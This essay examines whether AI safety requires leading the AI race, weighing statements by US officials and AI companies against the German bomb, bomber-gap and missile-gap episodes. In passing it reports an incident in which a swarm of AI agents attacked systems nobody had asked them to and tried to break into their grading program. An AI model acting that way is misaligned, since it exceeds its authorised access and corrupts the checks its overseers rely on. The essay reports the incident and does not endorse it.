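# Does Safety Require Leading in AI? The Arguments and Their Historical Precedents

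## What the argument says and what it assumes

People who argue that safety requires leading in artificial intelligence (AI) claim that a country or company can make the technology safe, or influence what others do with it, only if it is ahead. In their view, those that fall behind have to live with systems that others design and control. American officials use the argument against proposals to slow AI development. AI companies use it to explain why people who think the technology is dangerous are building it.

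Both uses appeared in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). When a reporter put the idea to President Donald Trump the next day, Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He said that winning would also help with the risks (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026).

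Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the administration's dealings with China on AI, had already gone further. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told an audience on 8 September (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). A week later, a member of Congress suggested to him that it does not matter who first develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Bessent disagreed (etnet, *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先*, 2026). "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," he said (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

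The companies made the argument earlier and in calmer language. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a Charter in 2018 on how it would handle artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic gave a more technical reason in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It said it exists largely because its founders thought safety research on the most capable systems was "necessary" and required an organisation able to build them. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is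 better for developers who care about safety to be among those in front.

### Some terms, and the setting

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. These systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers called parameters. Computers adjust the parameters during training on enormous quantities of data. Models improve with more data, better algorithms and more compute (processing power). In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", which showed that the gains from more compute and data are fairly predictable. That is a large part of why the companies now compete for chips and data centres.

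A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival might arrive first.

Alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend. Anthropic compares it to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. With good enough models, the engineers will be in the novice's position. Small failures have already happened. Amodei describes a 2026 incident, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Misuse is a separate danger, because a perfectly obedient model can still help its owner build a weapon or watch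 a population. The distinction matters in almost every argument about leading, because a more trustworthy owner is a remedy for misuse but only sometimes for misalignment.

When American officials talk about a race, they mean one with China. The United States has far more compute than China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House estimate that puts the American share at 74% of the world's total. The United States also restricts sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Chinese companies have responded by getting more out of fewer chips and releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Kumari cites figures that put Chinese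 open models at 41% of a year's downloads on Hugging Face. By another estimate in the same article, several of these models can do about three quarters of a set of engineering tasks for roughly a fifth of what American models cost. American models are still better at the most complex tasks.

### Four things a lead might be for

People who say "we must lead" have at least four purposes in mind, and often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

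The most direct version of the argument is denial, which means keeping a worse actor out of first place. Both countries and companies can use it. Bessent's talk of good guys and bad guys applies it to China, and Anthropic's bet applies it to other companies. OpenAI's Charter includes an unusual promise. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting, typically once that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This is consistent with denial, because someone who only wants to keep careless actors out of first place has no reason to compete with a careful one. Few other statements of the argument draw that conclusion.

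A lead can also give a developer time for safety work. A developer six months ahead can, in principle, spend some of those months testing and repairing a model without being overtaken. The buffer is the part of a lead that can be used this way. This version of the argument also applies to both countries and companies. Amodei wants democracies to slow down, but only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it on alignment. He did not think so in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

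The research version of the argument applies mainly to companies. Its premise is that some safety work requires access to frontier models. Anthropic gave four reasons for this. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a set of written principles, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods hold up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence that convinces everyone else will have to come from large models. OpenAI similarly reported in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, concluded in *The Checklist* (2024) that a company's safety work will suffer if the company runs short of compute, botches a big training run or misses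 a change of method.

Another argument is that leading in AI brings influence over the rules. Bessent said in May 2026 that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance, and that the lead was why Beijing was willing to discuss guardrails at all, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, prefers to seek influence through trade. In testimony covered in The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025), he urged the export of whole packages of American chips, algorithms and applications. Companies make the same case for themselves. Anthropic writes that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. OpenAI is pressing Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, as its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane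 (2026), explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. It is not obvious what such a company would lose by falling to third place, since legislators would presumably still listen to it.

The four purposes require different positions. Denial requires being first or close to first. Buying time requires a wide lead and a willingness to give it up. Safety research requires only a model close to the best. A large market share or control of the chips may be enough to influence rules. The needs of safety research therefore don't support the conclusion that "we must be first."

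### Six premises

Laid out in full, the argument needs these:

1. Someone will build very capable AI, whatever the speaker decides.
2. A rival is close enough to get there first if the speaker slows down.
3. That rival would handle the technology worse.
4. Whoever leads gains control over how the world uses AI, or at least real influence.
5. The leader will use the lead for safety.
6. Seeking the lead does not add more danger than it removes.

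If a company wants capable models only to study them, its argument does not depend on the claims about rivals. The company still has to show that it does this research and that its presence does not speed up AI development by others.

The premise people most often leave unargued is that the technology is inevitable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, responds bluntly to such claims. He argues that the executives set the pace themselves, so they can agree not to build superintelligence if they do not want it. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. One company could not stop the technology by following this advice, since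 four others would carry on, but the argument has some force when addressed to all of them together. The claim that "it is coming regardless" is true for each developer partly because the others believe it, and it weakens as more people are able to decide jointly.

Descriptions of how close China is vary widely, though the gap should be measurable. Bessent told reporters in May 2026 that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS' *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, but by September he was warning of what would follow if China pulled away. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart. Kratsios said the gap shrank between 2020 and 2024. At a Washington conference in September 2025, speakers agreed on little except that America must win, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the country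 needed a "metric for winning", as Axios reported in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). A gap claim is a public claim that a rival is ahead or about to overtake, which the speaker uses to justify going faster. Such claims have misled governments before, most famously in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. A closer rival also makes the race look more urgent while shrinking the leader's buffer, which is the time that hurrying was meant to buy.

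Saying that a rival would be "worse" can mean that it would develop AI less carefully or that it would use it more harmfully. Amodei makes both claims, arguing that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent, and that if they came through those they could dominate democracies militarily. The military concern depends on who holds the technology, while the alignment concern depends on how carefully it is developed, and neither nationality nor good intentions guarantee care. Beall (2025), in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saw a possible existential crisis if *any* nation developed superintelligence under present conditions, "particularly a hostile nation". On that view, a friendly winner lowers the danger without removing it, and the size of the reduction depends on how much of the danger is misuse.

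In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, disputes the premise about control. He asks what a country is supposed to lead in, since one can have the better model while the other has more robots, more factories and more AI in daily use. Drones still require people to find the minerals, build the airframes and train the units, however well a model scores on a test. He also points out that Amodei warns advanced AI may slip out of human control, but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. If the systems might not obey their makers, the first country to build them has not clearly won anything. This is a good objection to loose talk of winning. It is weaker against a narrower claim, which Bauschard accepts, that a large advantage in one particular capability, such as breaking into an enemy's computer networks,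 could matter a great deal.

Being ahead does not oblige a leader to use its lead for safety. Trump conceded on 13 September that some regulation was needed, but he gave no specifics and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". The next day he called the danger a hoax. A government that says it must lead for safety's sake, but also that there is little danger, has no plan for using its lead. Companies have at least put their intentions in writing, but these can change. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), omits both the sentence about the cutting edge and the promise to stop and assist. It does allow for periods of working with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

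The people who make the argument mostly admit that racing itself creates danger. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage development would become a competitive race with no time for precautions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems, and that safety-minded research might itself hasten dangerous technology. Amodei wrote in November 2026, "Being ahead also accelerates the field." Supporters and critics of the argument therefore mostly agree that racing adds danger, but disagree about how much.

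### Helpful or necessary

Most of these statements are more persuasive if one reads "must" as "helps". Amodei makes this weaker claim in a footnote about the "race to the top", his term for Anthropic's hope of improving its competitors' safety practices by example. He writes that the example has more effect from first place but still works to some extent from behind, which is believable. The Charter's "must", and its remark that advocacy alone would be insufficient, are claims that being at the frontier is necessary, and a single case of real influence from outside the frontier would refute them.

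If leading is necessary for safety, almost any expense or risk is justified to achieve it. If leading only helps, it has to be weighed against other ways of making AI safer, such as legal liability. Two days after Trump spoke, Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. American courts can hold a company liable whether or not it leads, but they can do little about a laboratory in Hangzhou, so liability doesn't answer the argument about China. Still, Bessent's remark shows that even the firmest believers in leading do not think safety comes from leading alone. Altman now writes that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone", a considerable change from 2018.

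### The case and the objection

The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that several groups can build powerful AI and at least one of them will. If the careful groups stop, a careless one will get there first and take alignment risks that the others would have avoided. If those risks don't end in disaster, it will hold a military advantage that may be impossible to reverse. Staying ahead prevents this, and only a careful developer that is ahead can slow down without being overtaken by a careless one. Amodei's version, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, is little more than two sentences long. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, because of the alignment risks and because of what a Chinese government could do with systems that worked.

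The main objection is that someone in Beijing can make the same argument about the United States, so each side's fear gives the other a reason to speed up. An American lead that Washington regards as a cushion may look from China like a closing window, as Bauschard puts it. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became entrenched. American rhetoric about the race also reaches China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for an American "sprint to superintelligence" before China. Chinese state media have accused Amodei of following a "cold war playbook", according to an Atlantic Council fellow cited in The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). A Brookings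 fellow in the same article thinks that tying chip controls to safety has made China reluctant to discuss either one separately. If each country speeds up in response to the other, both may reach AGI sooner, with less safety work done and little change in who gets there first.

Defenders can reply that one of two rivals may be right even if each fears the other. An American slowdown would not by itself reassure Beijing or slow it down. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, instead wants the two countries to slow down together. Otherwise, he told the Associated Press, "we risk running the same race with China, which could be equally dangerous". Bessent thinks the American lead makes talks between them possible. Some talks have followed, and Amodei notes that by November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But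 two governments afraid of an accident would have wanted a hotline whichever of them was ahead, so this is weak evidence that the lead brought it about.

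## Testing a gap claim: the German bomb, the bomber gap and the missile gap

When two rivals fear each other, one may have good reason to, depending partly on how advanced the other really is. The United States overestimated a rival three times between 1939 and 1961. Americans feared a German atomic bomb, then a Soviet lead in long-range bombers, then a Soviet lead in missiles. Most of the records are now open, so historians can compare each claim with the evidence behind it and with the truth. They can also ask who gained from the claim, when anyone corrected it, and what the United States built anyway.

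### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had realised five years earlier that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and he feared that German scientists would now use one in a bomb. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. Einstein warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. He asked the government to keep in regular contact with physicists and to help them get money and uranium.

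Einstein's evidence of a German effort was slight. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist whose father was a senior German official, belonged to an institute in Berlin that was repeating American work on uranium. But nobody had much to gain from exaggerating. The physicists had no large budget to defend, several were refugees from Hitler, and German science was as good as they thought.

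Roosevelt did not approve a serious programme until October 1941, after much prodding from Britain. That programme, the Manhattan Project, took 0.4% of American national output in its peak year, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022), an essay on what these episodes should teach people who work on AI.

Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, who ran arms production, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The project would have used materials and workers that other arms factories needed. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. German scientists continued small-scale research. The fear of a German bomb therefore had some basis until mid-1942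 but very little afterwards, just when the Americans were turning a research project into an industry.

The Allies took more than two years to find this out. The Alsos mission, an American team of soldiers and scientists, followed the advancing armies across Europe looking for German atomic research, and reached Strasbourg in November 1944. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers left there by Weizsäcker, whose job in Berlin had helped to raise the alarm. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one, which ended the alarm.

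Work on the American bomb did not slow down. The factories were running, and there was still a war against Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, heard from a British colleague late in 1944 that there was no German programme to deter. He resigned, the only scientist to do so. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why, according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Belfield quotes. Rotblat later recalled that colleagues who stayed most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the Pacific, and some feared for their careers. A reader who commented on Belfield's essay pointed out that Rotblat had no special access to the news about Germany. Others at Los Alamos could have learned it and resigned too, so the threat to deport Rotblat cannot fully explain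 why they stayed.

The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. By then the scientists had little say in the decision. Belfield thinks the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since no other power was willing to pay for them during the war. The decade is a guess, but it is much harder to dispute that the weapons came sooner because of fear of a German programme that hardly existed.

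### The bomber gap

In 1954, Americans in Moscow first saw the Bison, a Soviet heavy bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. On 13 July 1955, at the annual Aviation Day display, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons flying past in three groups. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice that many.

In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how these sightings became a forecast. All the Bisons came from one factory in Moscow. Analysts measured its floor space on photographs that German aircraft had taken during the Second World War, and calculated how many planes it could make if it used the space as efficiently as possible. They assumed that it ran two shifts and applied the "learning curve" of American aircraft makers, by which output rises at a predictable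 rate as workers gain experience. They also assumed that a second factory, which nobody had seen, would open when the first reached its peak. In 1956 the intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to attack the United States within four or five years. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons.

People also believed the figure of 500 because American planners had calculated that the Soviets would need about that many bombers to destroy the targets they were presumed to want to hit. Analysts who started from that presumption gave more weight to evidence that fitted it.

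The Air Force had a strong interest in the forecast because a large Soviet bomber force justified a large American one. So did Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force who wanted to be president. In 1956 he held three months of hearings, at which General Curtis LeMay testified that the Soviets would be stronger from 1958 and might feel they should attack (Michael Krepon, *The Bomber Gap*, Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

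Two kinds of evidence discredited the forecast, one of which was aerial photographs. The first U-2 spy planes flew over nine Soviet long-range bomber bases in June and July 1956 and photographed no Bisons at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War*. This was enough for the White House to refuse the Air Force extra B-52 bombers, according to the C&E Museum, though it did not prove that the factory had stopped making Bisons.

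Meanwhile a CIA office that studied the Soviet economy was examining the bombers' tail numbers. The Air Force believed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. The CIA's analysts saw planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. A second set of markings gave dates of manufacture, which left no time for the missing planes to have been built. The factory was building in batches of five, so output was about half of what the Air Force supposed. If so, the assumptions about shifts, floor space and Soviet aims were probably wrong as well. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

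By Belfield's figures, the Soviets had about 30 Bisons in 1956 and built only 93 in total. He adds that the United States expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers over the same years. The gap explains only part of that expansion, because most of those aircraft were medium-range B-47s, which the Air Force had begun buying before the Moscow display.

According to a popular story, the Soviets fooled the attachés by flying the same planes past repeatedly. Krepon tells it as fact, with ten bombers making six passes. Kaplan writes that some intelligence analysts suggested it years later and that nobody ever confirmed it. Even if this happened, it would explain only the count of 28. American analysts were responsible for the other steps that led to the figure of 500.

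### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States did not complete a successful ICBM test until November 1958. The Soviet achievements were frightening because American plans for retaliation relied on bombers at a limited number of bases, and analysts thought that about 100 missiles could destroy almost all of those bases before the bombers took off.

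The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), finished that December, was a national intelligence estimate, a joint forecast in which agencies can record dissents. The agencies expected the Soviets to have ten prototype missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ten. They thought the programme might already be on a "crash" basis. They had detected four launches from the new test range, two of which had carried satellites. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff objected that flight tests of an actual ICBM had not begun.

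In August 1958 the agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have its first ten missiles in 1959, its first 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They admitted in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958) that they had "no direct evidence" of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy the missile. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen the quantities arbitrarily to indicate what Soviet industry could do, not to estimate what the Soviets needed or would stockpile.

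Kaplan thinks the number 500 was left over from the bomber gap, and that the Air Force kept it but changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". By late 1957 the CIA's economists had won the argument about bombers, but almost everyone still believed the Soviets wanted a force able to cripple the United States. After Sputnik, it seemed they might be building that force with missiles.

Few people outside the agencies saw the caveats. In November 1957 a committee appointed by Eisenhower's government and chaired by Rowan Gaither warned of a coming year of maximum danger, when a Soviet surprise attack might leave the United States unable to hit back in strength. The Gaither report used an uncertain production forecast to set a date by which the country had to act.

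By the summer of 1958 the Soviets had tested six ICBMs and then paused. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, knew from experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. Six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, so Lanphier concluded that the CIA was missing some. Symington took him to see the agency's director, Allen Dulles. An interagency committee searched for the missing tests and found none. Dulles and his staff took several more months to accept that the forecast was wrong.

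The estimators changed their minds slowly, as the Soviets carried out fewer missile tests than expected. In a once-secret history that Bird and Bird also reprint, the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter describe a panel of outside experts that had expected 30 to 40 Soviet ICBM tests by mid-1959. When the panel met that August, it counted 25 and judged the programme "deliberate". The next estimates dropped the idea of a crash programme.

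The Air Force and the CIA still disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets would build. Major General James Walsh of Air Force intelligence thought that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, not just a force large enough to deter an attack. With help from American missile contractors, CIA analysts calculated that 500 operational missiles would require up to half a million construction workers and many factories, and they could see no sign of either. The Air Force answered that reconnaissance was missing the evidence. It kept its own list of suspected launch sites and handed it over only after the other agencies asked in writing. In the spring of 1960 a working group assessed about 95 possible locations and could confirm only the test range.

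Forecasts of how many Soviet missiles would be ready on their launchers fell in 1961, as figures from Parkinson and Potter and from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate the State Department has since published, gives the September 1961 figures.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, joint or CIA figure | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, joint or CIA figure | Mid-1963, Air Force |
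|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (that month) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap for the Senate in 1958 and for president in 1960. He blamed it on complacency, budget cuts and mismanagement under Eisenhower. Historians still disagree about how much he believed it. In office he joked about it with his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had called the gap a myth created by patriotic but emotional people in the Pentagon. Kennedy said he had helped spread the myth, according to a tape that opens the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, a public discussion among historians and a former intelligence officer.

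Better evidence arrived from several sources within a year. The Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, which ended flights over their territory, but that August a Corona satellite returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. By that summer satellites had photographed enough of the country to show several launch complexes still under construction and very little other sign of deployed missiles.

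In September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" and put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. The first Soviet ICBM flew well, but it was huge and awkward, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The agencies thought Soviet leaders had therefore decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. Good photographs also made the agencies' forecasts much more accurate. They now predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the Soviets had 91.

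American officials knew in late 1961 that there was no missile gap, but they did not yet know how far ahead the United States was. Many accounts say that the Americans counted exactly four Soviet missiles that year. The story comes from Ellsberg, and both Belfield and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeat it. But the historian John Prados said at the JFK Library that the number four never appeared in any American estimate; analysts worked it out later.

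The United States had about forty ICBMs in service by then, and it went on to build 1,000. Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many when the Soviets had so few. According to the historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the same event, the answer was political. Nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a big programme and leaving America behind in four years. Belfield thinks the scare brought American ICBMs forward by about five years. That is probably too much, since his own timeline includes a failed American test in June 1957, before Sputnik and the Gaither report. The United States was going to have ICBMs in any case, but the scare affected how many it bought and how quickly.

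Correcting the missile gap claim also did some damage. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that America was ahead. The Kennedy brothers had a private channel to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but nobody in their discussions suggested using it. Naftali believes that the public humiliation led Khrushchev to put pressure on the Americans around the world in 1962, and that this resulted in the Cuban missile crisis.

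### How the estimates went wrong

Missile analysts first estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build. Because they also believed that Soviet leaders wanted a large force as soon as possible, these estimates looked like predictions. When the agencies began to estimate what the Soviets actually planned, politicians suspected a trick. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearing that followed, demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. His suspicion had some basis, since a government can change its intentions faster than it can build a factory. But capacity only sets an upper limit, and in 1961 that limit was more than thirty times the actual number of Soviet missiles.

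The bomber forecast shows how cautious assumptions compound. An analyst who doubles the number of planes in the air, assumes the factory uses all its floor space and adds a night shift may have a reason for each choice, but the errors multiply. Five such assumptions, each 50% too high, produce a total more than seven times the true figure. A prudent analyst therefore has to make the allowance for safety once, at the end, where readers can see it.

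Self-interest is a good reason to check a claim, but a poor guide to whether it is true. The Air Force, Convair and Symington had a great deal to gain from the belief in a gap, but the Army and Navy also had an interest, because money for bombers and missiles was money they did not get. The CIA had something to gain too, since it was trying to win a place in military analysis. In August 1960 the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 50 missiles by the following summer, a quarter of the Air Force figure, and by June 1961 they had lowered their estimate to "a few". They were closest to being right, but Kaplan writes that hardly anyone took them seriously, partly because their motive was so obvious and partly because the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

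Secrecy made the mistake harder to spot. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap, but he could not explain his confidence to Congress without revealing the U-2. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958, the year the forecasts peaked. From then on they saw only Air Force figures. To be careful, they tested whether their conclusions would hold with as few as 150 Soviet missiles, but they did not know that other agencies were predicting 50.

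The Soviets also kept secrets, and they lied. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A U.S. officer spying for the Soviets had access to the American national estimates, which helped Khrushchev judge how well the boasts worked. Naftali thinks Khrushchev bluffed because he felt weak, and that he did not see he was encouraging the Americans to build the lead he feared.

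### Whether it was reasonable to act

A president who heard those boasts in 1959 could not easily ignore them, because Khrushchev was threatening West Berlin and acting as if he were ahead. Naftali doubts that any president without good intelligence could safely say that such an adversary was bluffing, or survive politically if he did. Kennedy said that if the country had to err, he wanted it to err on the side of security. The case for taking the threat seriously is even stronger for 1939. One reader who replied to Belfield argues that the physicists had to weigh the possible outcomes, including one in which Hitler alone had the bomb.

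"Erring on the side of security" treats a large arsenal as insurance against a small chance of catastrophe. That reasoning is sound as long as building the arsenal does not make the catastrophe more likely. But a country that builds hundreds of missiles may frighten its rival into doing the same. The argument therefore assumes that building too many missiles is safer than building too few, which was the point in dispute. According to Naftali, Soviet records opened decades later show that Moscow was not seeking the ability to strike first and was afraid of an American attack.

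The United States could also protect its forces without knowing how many missiles the Soviets had. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued in 1959 that the important question was how much of the American force could survive an attack and strike back, and that it mattered little who had more missiles. Spreading bombers over more bases, keeping some in the air and putting missiles on submarines made sense whether the Soviets had four missiles or four hundred. The Air Force liked dispersal and airborne patrols, which required more planes and wore out old ones sooner. It resisted the proposal to put bombers in hardened underground shelters. Its officers said the shelters would cost too much, but Kaplan thinks they really objected because shelters would have weakened the case for everything else.

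A government can also test a gap claim by paying for better intelligence, as Eisenhower did with the U-2 and Corona. He still grounded the U-2 for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because the Soviets were complaining and he hoped for an arms agreement. In these cases, gathering the intelligence cost much less than the country spent when it lacked that intelligence.

The defence justifies starting these weapons programmes much better than it justifies continuing them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, which otherwise warns against arms-race claims, accepts that American scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942. Belfield also calls the early decisions defensible in both the atomic and missile cases. Neither concession covers the months after November 1944 or the missiles that the United States ordered after September 1961, because by then the people in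 charge had the facts and kept building for other reasons.

### Belfield's warning to AI developers

Belfield fears that the well-meaning people who take the dangers of AI most seriously will come to believe that a careless or hostile opponent has a real chance, say more than 10%, of being first to AGI, and will then call for a sprint and join it. If the opponent is not sprinting, their main effect will be to make a dangerous technology arrive sooner, while its safety problems are still unsolved. He thinks the most likely version is an American project justified by fear of a Chinese one.

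Much of his essay describes working at RAND during the missile gap, an experience he expects people in AI safety to recognise. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and his colleagues believed that they were literally saving the world and that outsiders did not understand the danger. He and another young analyst declined to join the generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. The analysts were clever and sincere, but they were working on the wrong problem, and Ellsberg later wrote that they had made the world less safe. The comparison suggests that a strong sense of mission is no evidence that a race exists, though it doesn't show that people worried about AI are wrong.

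Belfield advises being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before calling for a sprint. He suggests watching whether top researchers stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power are going and what governments are spending. He also tells experts to be wary when someone says that the proof of a race is secret, and to remember that governments cannot run such projects without them. Other Manhattan Project scientists could have left, as Joseph Rotblat did.

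Some of this is now out of date. Belfield imagined a sprint costing 0.4% of American output, or about $84 billion a year, but four American technology companies now plan to spend nearly eight times that in 2026. They are openly competing with one another for customers as well as for AGI, and would continue if China dropped out, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are really in a race. But a claim about China can still be false, and it can still do harm, because it is mainly used to argue that none of them should slow down or accept regulation.

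His advice may also be harder to follow with AI than with missiles. An ICBM of the 1950s needed railway lines, launch pads and thousands of workers, and a satellite could photograph them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that progress in AI is comparatively easy to fake and that rivals may spend heavily to match abilities nobody has. Data centres are large and visible, but seeing one doesn't reveal what its models can do. This makes false gap claims more likely to go uncorrected and honest ones harder to prove.

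Another reader objected that most of the risk from AI comes from accidents, so even a well-meaning opponent is enough to create a dangerous race. This is a fair correction to Belfield's picture of an opponent who is likely to misuse the technology, but it does not support sprinting. If the danger is that someone will build a system nobody can control, a country that hurries because of a mistaken gap claim makes itself the most likely place for an accident.

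The most serious reply concerns the choice of cases. A reader named Stefan pointed out that Belfield describes two false alarms at length and mentions errors in the other direction only in passing, so his cases can't show whether governments usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield agreed, and said he had not tried to establish a pattern, only to give researchers a story to remember when somebody told them they were in a race. He does have further examples. In the 1970s, Moscow assumed that the United States would cheat on the new treaty banning biological weapons, and it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Richard Nixon had shut down the American programme. But Belfield also notes that American experts expected the Soviets to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when in fact they tested one in 1949.

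## Testing for the opposite error: rivals who were closer than believed

Three Soviet cases support people who warn that a rival is close. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb earlier than American intelligence expected. It then built a hydrogen bomb, which several leading American scientists had hoped nobody would build. It also ran a huge biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own.

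### The Soviet atomic bomb

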